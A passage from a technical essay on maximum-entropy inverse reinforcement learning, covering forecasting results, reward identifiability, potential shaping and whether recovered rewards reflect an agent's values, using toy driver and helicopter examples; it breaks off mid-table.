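Ziebart and colleagues also tested the model on behavior without an obvious destination, using a survey of how 12,248 Americans spent a day. They sorted activities into 18 classes and measured how many bits each model needed to describe one person's day. Treating all classes as equally likely took 1,200.9 bits, which implies that the day was divided into 288 five-minute steps. A Markov model took 122.6 bits and the maximum entropy model 118.3, or perplexities of 1.34 and 1.33 per step. Both are low, presumably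 because people are usually still doing what they were doing five minutes earlier. The maximum entropy model also used each person's age and gender and the time of day, so its small advantage may not come from the reward at all. Ziebart and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

Ziebart extended the tests to pedestrians in his thesis, using several weeks of indoor movement data.

### Google Maps

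*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies the same family of models to a road network with 200 million states. Rawat and Rust report that the data contain 110 million trips and believe this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. The table shows some results for car trips in a set of metropolitan areas.

| Model | Form of reward | Log loss | Exact route matches |
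|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | travel time | none | 40.3% |
| Action-based | linear | 3.93 | 45.2% |
| Maximum entropy | linear | 4.44 | 45.2% |
| Maximum entropy | sparse linear | 26.75 | 49.2% |
| Action-based | neural network plus sparse linear | 2.97 | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | neural network plus sparse linear | 2.89 | 50.1% |

Replacing the linear reward with a sparse linear one, which has many possible weights, most of them set to zero, raises the maximum entropy model's exact matches by four percentage points. It also makes the log loss six times as large. The model picks the right route more often, but when it is wrong, it can give the driver's actual route almost no probability.

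These results also weaken the 2008 finding that the maximum entropy model predicts better than the action-based one. Google's researchers compared the two models using four forms of reward for both cars and two-wheelers, and the action-based model had the lower log loss in five of the eight comparisons. So the forecast with the lowest worst-case loss isn't always the most accurate in practice.

The comparison doesn't include a model that works without a reward. Google's researchers explain that a policy has to depend on the destination, so a table of action probabilities would grow with the square of the number of states. With 200 million states, there are 4 × 10¹⁶ pairs of location and destination, so even 110 million trips are little data for such a table. The researchers also needed fast answers. They can compute the reward of each road segment in advance and then run an ordinary route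 search, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

### Centaur and other predictors without a reward

Researchers now have enough data to predict choices in psychology experiments without a reward function. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained further on written transcripts of 160 experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur gives a probability for each possible response and contains no explicit reward function.

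Binz and colleagues kept 10% of participants out of the training data and scored the models on predicting those participants' choices. Centaur's average log loss was 0.44 in natural-log units, compared with 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks and 0.58 for Llama without Centaur's extra training. These losses correspond to perplexities of 1.55, 1.75 and 1.79. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

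The specialized models that Centaur outperformed included reinforcement learning models, which use a reward to predict behavior. But this isn't a direct test of MCE, because in many of these experiments the reward is the points on offer, so a model doesn't have to infer it from behavior.

Centaur also did well on unfamiliar tasks, where one might expect a model with a reward to do better. In one experiment, participants chose repeatedly among three options with uncertain payoffs. The training data included similar tasks with two options or more than three, but none with exactly three. Centaur's log loss was 0.42, compared with 0.98 for the specialized model and 1.10 for giving each option equal probability. When Binz and colleagues tested a familiar task with a new cover story, about magic carpets instead of spaceships, Centaur had a log loss of 0.51 and the specialized model 0.61.

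Critics have mostly questioned what we can infer about the mind from this accuracy. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argues that Centaur leads away from unified theories of cognition and toward a model of behavior "sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that if we compare only outputs, a system that thinks may look equivalent to one that doesn't. These objections don't undermine the forecasts' accuracy, but they would apply equally to inferring a person's values from an accurate MCE model.

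*mini-psych-agent* (2026) works at a smaller scale, using a separate recurrent neural network for each task. Across 23 tasks, the networks' log loss on human choices averaged 0.491, using natural logs. These tasks differ too much from Centaur's to rank the two approaches.

The paper also shows how likelihood can mislead. In an n-back task, people watch a stream of letters and report whether each one matches the letter a fixed number of places earlier. An agent that always answers "no match" detects nothing, yet its answers have a higher average log probability under the network fitted to people than real people's answers do (−0.249 against −0.458). This happens because the score measures how probable the agent's choices are under a model of people. As a forecast of people, "always no match" would have infinite log loss as soon as anyone reported a match.

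### When a reward helps prediction

A rule of thumb from statistics explains much of this pattern. Each parameter fitted to n trips adds about 0.72/n bits to the expected log loss of the next forecast. A frequency table has many parameters, but with enough data it can match any policy that depends only on the current state. An MCE model has only one parameter per feature, but if the driver doesn't behave as the model assumes, some of the model's excess loss remains no matter how many trips it is fitted to.

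On the motorway, when the driver never stays in a jam, the MCE forecaster loses 0.25 bits more per trip than a forecaster who knew her policy. A frequency table for that problem has two parameters instead of one, so it predicts better than MCE after a handful of trips. With Pittsburgh's 600,000 probabilities per destination, the same rule suggests that a table would need about 430,000 trips to each destination to overtake MCE, even if MCE lost 1 bit more per trip than a forecaster who knew the drivers' policy. This is an overestimate, because most roads are irrelevant to any given trip, but it shows why frequency counts are a poor way to predict taxi routes. A large neural network can share what it learns across situations, so it can need fewer trips than a table.

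In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) used a driving simulation to test the effect of assuming a reward. A robot car had two trucks ahead of it and did best by merging in front of a simulated human driver, who had to make room. One version of the robot inferred the driver's reward and assumed she maximized it. Other versions used a neural network to predict her plan directly.

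When the driver behaved as assumed, the version that inferred a reward needed the least data. A network trained only on data collected in advance failed to improve even with a lot more data, because the data didn't cover the right situations. When the driver departed from the assumptions, inferring a reward still worked surprisingly well. But Swamy and colleagues found that this was partly because its wrong predictions happened to suit the robot's short-range planning, not because it predicted her better. They scored each version by how well the robot drove, so the results are only indirect evidence about log loss.

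The evidence therefore suggests that including a reward in the model helps predict purposeful behavior when data are scarce, although much of this evidence comes from simulations and from the Pittsburgh taxis. When data are plentiful, a predictor without a reward can beat specialized models, as Centaur did. A more decisive test would train an MCE model and a modern sequence model on the same people's choices, vary the amount of training data, and compare their log losses.

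Economists face the same problem as the forecaster after the roadworks. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and has seldom varied the tax, so past records give little evidence of how buyers would respond to a cut. Economists estimated buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate a lower one, but only an actual tax cut could show whether the forecast is accurate.

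## What is the recovered reward in this derivation?

On the coast road, the fit gives a weight of −1 bit per kilometer. This weight measures the change in entropy per kilometer, whereas one would expect to measure a liking for coast roads in money or minutes.

### A price in entropy

The weights enter the derivation as *Lagrange multipliers*, numbers that replace a constraint with a price. Instead of requiring a policy's feature expectations μ(π) to equal the observed averages c, we let the policy have any averages and add a charge for each unit of difference. Gleave and Toyer call θ a set of "penalty weights" at this stage and only later interpret it as a reward. The quantity to maximize is

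H(π) + θ·(μ(π) − c)

For a given θ, the MCE recursion finds the policy that maximizes this. The maximum is V(start) − θ·c, the forecast's constant log loss, and the fit chooses the θ that makes it smallest. At that θ the policy's averages equal c, so the charge is zero and only the entropy is left. The highest entropy that the averages allow is therefore

H*(c) = min over θ of [ V(start) − θ·c ]

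If the required average changes slightly, so does the best θ. Because θ was already at a minimum, its change has no first-order effect on H*, so H* changes at a rate of −θ. A feature's weight is therefore the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as that feature's required average rises.

| Required average on the coast road | Maximum entropy | Weight per km |
|---|---|---|
| 4/7 km | 1.379 bits | −1 |
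| 5/7 km | 1.495 bits | −0.638 |
| 1 km | 1.585 bits | 0 |
| 9/7 km | 1.495 bits | 0.638 |
| 10/7 km | 1.379 bits | 1 |

At 4/7 km, raising the required average by 0.01 km raises the maximum entropy by about 0.01 bits. For the commuter, whose weight on local roads is 1.585, raising the required share of mornings from 75% to 76% lowers the maximum causal entropy by about 0.016 bits. The sign of the weight on the coast road depends only on whether the average is above or below 1 km, the average under equal odds. (The weight also depends on how the modeler lists the actions, as with the two lanes of road B.)

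Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, derive the same kind of minimization for very large populations in which each agent responds to the population as a whole. They use α for the multipliers and θ_E for the weights in the expert's unknown reward. Their proof that the maximum entropy policy does as well as the expert uses θ_E but not α.

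In general α and θ_E can't be equal in that setting, because the expert is exactly optimal. On the coast road, an optimal driver who likes the coast always takes the 2 km route, whether she likes it a lot or a little. Her average is 2 km in both cases, and the fitted weight grows without limit.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, allow any cost function (a cost is a reward with its sign changed), so each state-action pair has its own multiplier. Without a penalty on the cost function, the policy must match how often the expert takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. They prove that the recovered cost is the set of multipliers for these constraints, and that reinforcement learning with this cost and an entropy bonus reproduces the expert's behavior.

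Ho and Ermon ask why a learner whose goal is to imitate should compute a cost function first. They present an algorithm that learns the policy directly, and report that it imitates complex behavior much better than earlier methods that also need no model of the dynamics.

### What the minimax theorem uses

The minimax theorem assumes nothing about the agent's reward, and log loss scores only the predicted probabilities, not the weights θ. A forecaster who computes her probabilities from weights has the same loss on every trip as one who copies those probabilities from a table.

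Ziebart and colleagues' advice to read utilities as "potentials" comes from their adaptation of influence diagrams, charts of decisions, uncertain events and utilities. People usually solve such a diagram by finding the decisions with the highest expected utility. In the MCE version, a utility is only a number whose exponential is proportional to a probability.

Ziebart and colleagues are less cautious in the same paper's section on games. They describe modeling interactions as important for uncovering the motives of negotiating parties, and they try to recover the agents' utilities from their behavior. In the simulations, the researchers had assigned those utilities themselves.

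### What matching the features guarantees

The strongest link between the MCE model and the agent's values is the result of Abbeel and Ng that matching her features also matches her expected reward, if her true reward is w·f for some unknown w:

w·μ(π) = w·c

The recovered weights θ don't appear in this line. The guarantee holds whether θ resembles w, differs from it or has the opposite sign.

The agent doesn't have to be good at getting what she wants. Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying to maximize the reward, "without necessarily succeeding". The two lists of averages also only have to match approximately. If they are within a distance ε of each other, and the absolute values of the weights in w add up to at most 1, the expected rewards differ by at most ε.

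The policy also doesn't have to be the MCE policy, since every member of Γ has the same averages. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm usually finds a different one. It starts with an arbitrary policy, looks for weights under which the expert does better than the policies found so far, and adds the policy that is optimal for those weights. When it can't find such weights, it mixes the policies to match the expert's averages.

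In the coast road example, suppose the algorithm starts with a policy of always driving inland. The expert's average of 4/7 km is higher than this policy's 0 km, so the algorithm tries a weight of +1 and adds the policy of always taking the 2 km route. If it starts with the 2 km route instead, it tries −1 and adds the inland policy. In both cases it ends with the same mixture, 5/7 inland and 2/7 on the 2 km route. The guarantee covers this mixture, even though the weight that led to it can have either sign.

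The guarantee does require the true reward to be made up of the listed features. Suppose the driver values each kilometer of coast at 1. The 2 km route also passes a lighthouse, which she values at 1 but the modeler hasn't counted. If her probabilities are (5/7, 0, 2/7), she earns 6/7 per trip. The MCE policy passes the lighthouse only half as often and earns 5/7. Abbeel and Ng show that the shortfall is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features leave out.

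A modeler can have both the performance guarantee and the log loss guarantee without interpreting θ. The abstract of Ziebart's thesis attributes the first to matching the features, citing Abbeel and Ng, and the second to being otherwise as uncertain as possible, citing Grünwald and Dawid.

### Maximizing the recovered reward

Using θ as a goal differs from using it to imitate the driver. Suppose she values each kilometer of coast at 1, but she holds the map upside down and swaps the inland route with the 2 km coast route. She means to take the 2 km route on four trips in seven, the 1 km route on two and the inland route on one. Her actual probabilities for the inland, 1 km and 2 km routes are therefore (4/7, 2/7, 1/7).

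The MCE forecast of her behavior is exactly right, but the recovered weight is −1 and her true weight is +1. The table shows what several policies would earn under her true reward.

| Policy | Expected reward per trip |
|---|---|
| Maximize the recovered reward | 0 |
| Imitate her | 4/7 |
| Choose a route at random | 1 |
| Maximize her true reward | 2 |

A navigation program that imitates her makes her mistakes as often as she does. One that maximizes the recovered reward always sends her inland, so she never sees the coast. Partial optimization also makes the outcome worse. If the program doubles the weight to −2 and applies the recursion again, the average distance falls from 4/7 km to 2/7 km.

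More data on her trips wouldn't correct the sign, because the fit can never show an agent doing worse than the policy it would predict with no features at all. To see why, call that policy u and the MCE policy m. For the fitted θ, the MCE policy maximizes H(π) + θ·μ(π) over all policies, so

H(m) + θ·c ≥ H(u) + θ·μ(u)

But u has the highest causal entropy of any policy, so H(u) is at least H(m), and therefore θ·c ≥ θ·μ(u). Every agent does at least as well as u under the recovered reward. In the coast road example, u chooses at random, so if a driver gets less coast than random choice would give her, the recovered reward must assign a negative value to coast.

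Gleave and Toyer write that if an imitating policy is optimal under some reward weights, we can reasonably call those weights an estimate of the demonstrator's own. The MCE policy is optimal under the recovered weights only if entropy counts as part of the reward. On the coast road, its entropy of 1.379 bits and recovered reward of −0.571 add up to 0.807. The fit uses this total, and always driving inland has a lower one because it scores 0 on both terms. Always driving inland becomes optimal only when we drop the entropy term.

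### The helicopter

In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues successfully maximized a recovered reward in a simulation of a helicopter hovering in place. To produce imperfect demonstrations, they added noise to the actions of the optimal controller for a known cost function and recorded five runs of 100 time steps each. They then fitted an MCE model and a maximum margin model to these runs, computed the optimal controller for each recovered cost, and measured its performance by the original cost.

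The maximum margin controller did poorly. Ziebart and colleagues explain that no cost function has an optimal trajectory that matches the features of the noisy demonstrations. The controller based on the MCE cost did better than the demonstrations. They claim that, because the cost is quadratic, this controller is "always at least as good as the demonstrated behavior" and often better. They don't prove the claim, but it follows from special properties of the problem.

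The helicopter's dynamics are linear, meaning its next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the controls, plus random disturbances. The cost is quadratic, meaning it adds up squares and products of the state variables and of the controls. The optimal controls are therefore a linear function of the state. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* (2022) shows that, for dynamics without disturbances, the MCE policy is these optimal controls plus independent, zero-mean Gaussian noise. *Variational Dynamic Programming for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) gives the same result for dynamics with Gaussian disturbances.

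Optimizing the recovered cost therefore only removes the noise from the imitating policy. Because the dynamics are linear, the noise adds a deviation to each state and control that averages zero and is unrelated to the noise-free path. The average square of a state variable is then its noise-free average square plus the average square of the deviation, so removing the noise can't raise it. Nor can removing the noise raise any quadratic cost that never rewards deviations. If the model matches all the averages that enter the true cost, the imitating policy has the same true cost as the demonstrations, and the noise-free controller's true cost is no higher.

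A one-step example shows how little this depends on the recovered weights. A helicopter is 2 m to the right of its target, and the pilot's moves are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 m to the left and a standard deviation of 1 m. The squared length of the move and the squared distance from the target afterward both average 2 m². The optimized controller always moves exactly 1 m to the left, which reduces both to 1 m², so the cost halves however the pilot weighs accuracy against effort.

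Now suppose another pilot has the controls reversed, so that his moves average 1 m to the right with the same noise. His average squared distance from the target is 10. The fitted model assigns a positive reward to distance from the target, as though he wanted to be far away. The optimized controller always moves exactly 1 m to the right, for a squared distance of 9. This is better than the pilot's 10, as claimed, but worse than the 4 that would result from doing nothing.

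So the claim can hold even when the recovered reward has the wrong sign, because the improvement comes from removing noise. In the coast road example, removing the randomness also changes the driver's average distance on the coast, from 4/7 km to 0.

The true cost also has to be quadratic. Suppose the first pilot cares only about avoiding an obstacle 1 m to the right of the target, and incurs a cost whenever he ends up within half a meter of it. His noisy moves end in this zone 38% of the time, while the optimized controller ends there every time.

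The experiment couldn't reveal problems of this kind. Its demonstrator was an optimal controller with added noise, and the true cost function was quadratic, so removing the noise should recover something close to the original controller. A pilot who misread his instruments would have been a harder test.

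## Can perfect prediction single out the agent's reward?

Suppose a forecaster has unlimited records of the motorway driver and knows her policy exactly. She takes the motorway on 46.4% of mornings and stays in a third of the jams she meets. Suppose also she is soft-optimal for some reward, with a known amount of randomness. The forecaster would learn nothing from more mornings like these, so if two rewards both produce this policy, the forecaster can't tell them apart with any amount of such data.

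### A reward that fits any policy

There is always at least one reward that fits. Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, write it down directly from the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Working backward from the last step shows that π is soft-optimal for this reward. At the last step, the exponentials of the rewards are the action probabilities, which add up to 1, so V = log 1 = 0. The step before it therefore has no future value to add, and the same calculation gives V = 0 there and at every earlier step. Q(s, a) is then equal to the reward, log π(a|s), and the recursion returns π.

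The proof requires only that π depend on the state and give every available action some probability. A coin that lands heads three times in four meets both conditions. Its reward is −0.415 bits for heads and −2 bits for tails, as if it preferred heads. A good fit therefore can't confirm that a reward produced the behavior, because whatever the agent does, some reward fits it. Van der Laan and colleagues accept this, writing that the recovered reward remains well defined when the agent doesn't choose as the model assumes, but need not be the agent's own.

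For the driver, the log-policy reward is −0.90 for the side road, −1.11 for the motorway, −0.58 for leaving a jam and −1.58 for staying in one. On the present road it gives the same forecast as the delay reward, both at home and in a jam. If the motorway were jammed every morning, its Q under the delay reward would fall to −2.415, against −1 for the side road, and she would take the motorway with probability 0.273. Under the log-policy reward, V is zero whether the motorway is jammed or clear, so the forecast would stay at 0.464.

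### How many rewards fit

The *feasible set* is the set of all rewards that explain the observed behavior equally well under a given *behavioral model*, an assumption about how a reward produces a policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set for soft-optimal agents. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the policy π and has those numbers as its values V:

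r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − E[v(s′)]

With discounting, γ multiplies the last term. Setting every v to zero gives the log-policy reward, and setting v to the values from the delay recursion gives the delay reward. Since every reward has some values V, this formula covers every reward that produces the policy.

Cao and colleagues also count how many of the reward's numbers the policy leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because those in each state must add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one per state. For Pittsburgh's road network, that would be about 300,000 free numbers for each destination.

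If we keep the reward for a clear motorway at zero, the driver has four rewards and two free probabilities, which leaves two numbers free. One is a constant added to both options at home, which never affects her choices. The other is how she feels about jams. The table shows four members of the feasible set, with rewards in bits. Under all four, she stays in a third of her jams.

| Reward | Side road | Motorway | Leaving a jam | Staying in it | Motorway use now | If always jammed |
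|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | −1 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 46.4% | 27.3% |
| Log-policy | −0.90 | −1.11 | −0.58 | −1.58 | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Discomfort | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 46.4% | 51.5% |
| Jam-loving | 0 | −1.5 | 2 | 1 | 46.4% | 68.0% |

With other values for a jam, the probability in the last column can be anything strictly between 0 and 1. So a forecaster who has a perfect forecast for the present road and assumes she is soft-optimal still learns nothing about how often she would use a motorway that is always jammed.

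### Potential shaping

These rewards are related by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as adding

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero once the trip is over. Take the delay reward, pay the driver 3 bits extra for whatever she does in a jam, and charge her 3 bits each time she runs into one. (Φ is −3 in a jam and 0 elsewhere.) The payment and the charge cancel on every trip, so her behavior stays the same however often the motorway jams.

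But records of her actions can't show when she incurs the penalty. Half of her motorway trips run into a jam, so a penalty of 1.5 bits for each use of the motorway has the same average. This swap is an *S′-redistribution*, Skalse and colleagues' term for any change that preserves the average reward of each action under the present dynamics. Averaging the penalty and adding 1 bit to both options at home turns the delay reward into the discomfort reward in the table. If the motorway then jams every morning, she loses 1.5 bits and gains 3 on each trip under the discomfort reward, so it predicts more motorway use instead of less.

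### What the list of features adds

An MCE fit with only a few features usually gives a single θ, but the reward it implies depends on the modeler's choice of features as well as the data. If delay is the only feature, the driver's policy fixes its weight at −1. A second modeler might instead count discomfort, at half a unit for each use of the motorway and one more for waiting out a jam. That fit also gives a weight of −1 and makes the same forecast.

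The two modelers can't settle their disagreement from her records. On this road, the average delay is 1 plus the average discomfort under every possible policy, so a model that matches one average also matches the other. A third modeler who lists both features finds that any two weights adding up to −1 fit equally well. The first two each get a unique answer only because they left out one of the features.

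A short list does make a good fit harder to achieve. One weight on delay has to account for two probabilities, and it couldn't do so if the driver used the motorway on 61.9% of mornings and never stayed in a jam. So the fit is some evidence about the pattern of her choices, but it supports delay and discomfort equally well.

Van der Laan and colleagues spell out what the modeler contributes. In each state, the modeler fixes either the reward of one action or an average over several, and the observed policy determines the rest. Economists often set the reward for doing nothing to zero. In the motorway example, setting the rewards for taking the side road and for leaving a jam to zero gives the discomfort reward, while setting them to −1 and −3 gives the delay reward. The method is sound if the modeler knows those two numbers, but that requires already knowing how much the driver minds a jam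 that she leaves.

### What all the rewards agree on

Some conclusions don't depend on this choice. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, the difference in expected reward between any two policies is the same under every reward in the feasible set. For example, suppose one policy always takes the side road, and another always takes the motorway and leaves any jam. Their expected rewards are −1 and −1.5 under the delay reward, and 0 and −0.5 under the jam-loving reward. The difference is 0.5 bits under both, and also under the other two rewards.

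Two rewards in the set differ by v(s) − E[v(s′)] at each step. Over a trip, these terms cancel just as the V terms did in the minimax proof, leaving only a starting value that is the same for every policy. All the rewards therefore rank policies in the same order, and a navigation program that maximized any one of them on the present road would choose the side road. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive constant.

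The rewards no longer agree once the motorway is always jammed. The side road is then 2 bits better under the delay reward but 0.5 bits worse under the jam-loving reward, so a program using the jam-loving reward would send the driver into the jam. Van der Laan and colleagues list purposes for which a modeler needs the exact reward and not just any member of the set, including evaluating policies under different dynamics or discount factors and interpreting the reward's structure. Reading the reward as a description of what the driver likes is an example of interpreting its structure. The four rewards differ even on whether leaving a jam is bad, neutral or good.

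### Watching the driver on a second road

Behavior under different dynamics can narrow the set of possible rewards. Suppose the motorway is always jammed and the forecaster sees the driver take it on 27.3% of mornings. Then only the delay reward and its constant shifts remain. The constant never affects her behavior, because she makes exactly one choice at home on each trip.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the agent is soft-optimal for the same reward in both and the environments differ sufficiently. The precise condition is that only constant state values can offset a change in the reward so that behavior stays the same in both environments. Observing two agents who share a reward but discount the future at different rates can also suffice. Cao and colleagues connect the problem to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument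 that people's decision rules change when government policy does, so a pattern found under one policy may not hold under another.

They add that the equations must also be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the reward. If jams became only slightly more common, at 60% of mornings, the delay reward would predict motorway use of 42.3%, against 46.4% for the log-policy reward. Detecting this difference of about four percentage points takes roughly twenty times as many mornings as detecting a difference of nineteen.

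A single environment can be enough if the reward is the same at every step and there is a deadline. The agent's choices change as fewer steps remain, which helps separate the immediate reward from the value of the future. Cao and colleagues require that the modeler know the reward for the final state, that the agent be able to reach every state in the same number of steps, and that different actions lead to sufficiently different amounts of time in each state. A deadline doesn't help with the motorway driver, because she faces each choice at only one point in her trip.

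### Choosing where to watch, and carrying a reward over

If demonstrations are hard to obtain, the modeler's choice of environments matters. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a program choose the dynamics in which an expert demonstrates next. The program first tries each option in turn to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the dynamics under which the expert's behavior would be most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

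They prove that the learned policy's shortfall in the worst of the available dynamics then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. For dynamics outside that list, the policy has a further error from parts of the reward that can't be inferred from any listed environment. More demonstrations in those environments can't reduce this error.

The experiments used simulated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 available sets of dynamics. After 100 demonstrations, Villin and colleagues tested each method on 1,000 new sets of dynamics. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100, for two versions of the experiment. In the first, the ten training dynamics differed evenly from one another. In the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest.

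| Method | Dynamics observed | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the expert's actions | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Infer a reward | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Infer a reward, taking dynamics in turn | ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward, choosing after a first phase | ten | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Infer a reward, choosing from the start | ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With only one environment, inferring a reward transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. The motorway example suggests this would happen, because a modeler with one environment has no evidence for choosing among the rewards in the feasible set. Inferring a reward has an advantage only when the expert has demonstrated in several environments.

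In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, the program did as well with 20 demonstrations when it chose the mazes from the start as it did with 100 when it took them in turn. It often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a soft-optimal expert wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all worth the same.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the case where the expert can demonstrate in only one environment and a program has to act in another. The obvious method estimates the reward in the first environment and then plans in the second as if the estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate carries into the plan. They propose solving both problems together, which cancels the main effect of that error.

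They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, and altered how patients respond to treatment in the second environment. When expert data were scarce, the joint method cut the mean squared error in the estimated values of states from 83.38 to 6.74, but the shortfall of the resulting treatment policy fell only from 0.171 to 0.168.

These numbers measure estimation error. To get a single reward, Hao and colleagues fix the reward for giving no treatment. They say their paper is about what happens after someone makes such a choice, not whether the choice is right. If it is wrong, perfect estimation doesn't help. Suppose a driver minds delay and would use the motorway on 27.3% of mornings on the jammed road. A forecaster who set the rewards for taking the side road and for leaving a jam to zero would predict 51.5%.

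Both papers also assume that the expert is soft-optimal. Hao and colleagues call this the key assumption that lets them infer the shared reward. Villin and colleagues generate their demonstrations from a soft-optimal policy and give the program the policy's degree of randomness. They show that a wrong value adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. The expert doesn't misread a map in either set of experiments.

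### When the way of planning is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption. They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and the *planner* p is a rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, habits and biases. A pair explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

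Any reward can be part of such a pair, since we can choose a planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but the result has serious consequences. They apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a program adopts to try to serve the agent, there is a possible reward under which that policy's loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could have under any reward.

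Watching the agent in more environments doesn't remove this ambiguity. Suppose one driver dislikes delay and is soft-optimal, while another enjoys delay but plans backward, so that she is less likely to choose the options that are better for her. If the first driver's planner is p, the second's is −p, which Armstrong and Mindermann define by −p(R) = p(−R). Because the second driver's reward is also the negative of the first's, both drivers have the same policy on every road, however often the motorway jams. Observing a second road therefore lets a modeler identify the reward only if the modeler already knows how the driver plans.

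### Does simplicity settle it?

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and they point to three kinds of *degenerate* pair that are nearly as short as any pair can be:

- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
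- a planner that takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for the action that π takes and 0 for the rest;
- a planner that takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward, with the second reward multiplied by −1.

The planner that maximizes immediate reward resembles the log-policy construction because in both, the modeler copies the policy into the reward and leaves nothing to plan.

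Given any pair of planner and reward that explains the behavior, a program needs only a little extra code to compute π by running the planner on the reward. It needs only a little more to build each degenerate pair from π. So no explanation, including the true one, can be much shorter than the degenerate ones. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes very little code, so a person's real reward and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

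Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a pair we would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what a person will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as rational, and the same person's view changes from day to day, so a reasonable pair contains choices that aren't in the behavior. They present this claim as a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments.

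Small differences in length can make one explanation much more probable than another, but which explanation is shorter depends on the programming language. A common measure of simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If reversing both signs adds ten bits, the original pair is about a thousand times as probable as its opposite. But in a language whose built-in search finds the lowest value instead of the highest, the reversed pair could be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their own result also depends on the language, since someone could design one in which the true pair is a single character. They claim it only for languages that can express operations like a change of sign briefly.

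Another objection is that the same argument seems to give us reason to doubt the laws of physics. Physicists explain the history of the universe by laws and initial conditions. A "law" that ignored the initial conditions it was given and printed out the history would be about as short as the real laws and initial conditions together, because it could contain both and compute the history from them. Nobody doubts the real laws because of this. Perhaps, then, we should find the shortest program that predicts a person and look inside it for a planner and a reward.

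This would help if the program had such parts. In physics, our shortest description does separate the laws from the starting point. But the shortest program that predicts a person might describe neurons and their connections, with no part that corresponds to a reward. Choosing the shortest program would then give us an excellent forecast, but we still wouldn't know what the person wants. Steven Byrnes raised a similar point in a comment to Armstrong on the AI Alignment Forum. He asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed Armstrong would say no, unless we also had a function that takes the model and returns beliefs, preferences and biases.

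People constantly infer one another's preferences and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they didn't learn these from observation alone. The assumption of soft-optimality can play the same role because it specifies the planner, but if it is false, the recovered reward can be wrong even when the forecast is perfect.

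## Does a better forecast of behavior give a better estimate of values?

In the driver's home town, the coast roads are the windy ones. Her three routes have 0, 1 and 2 km of coast road, and 0, 1 and 2 units of wind. She doesn't mind the coast, but each unit of wind lowers a route's value to her by 1 bit, so she takes the routes with probabilities (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). A modeler who counts only the coast recovers a weight of −1 bit per kilometer of coast road. The modeler's forecast has the smallest worst-case log loss given her average coast distance. It also matches her probabilities exactly, so more records wouldn't improve it.

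She then moves to a town with two routes. One goes over a hill, with no coast and 2 units of wind. The other follows a bay, with 2 km of coast and no wind. The model gives the hill route a probability of 80%, but she takes it only 20% of the time. The model's expected log loss is 1.92 bits, nearly twice the 1 bit from a forecast that gives each route 50%.

Suppose a second modeler counts wind, but thinks she minds it twice as much as she does. A third counts both coast and wind. Records from home determine only the sum of the two weights, −1, so a light penalty on the squared weights divides it equally. The table gives expected losses in bits.

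| Model | At home | In the new town |
|---|---|---|
| Coast, weight −1 | 1.38 | 1.92 |
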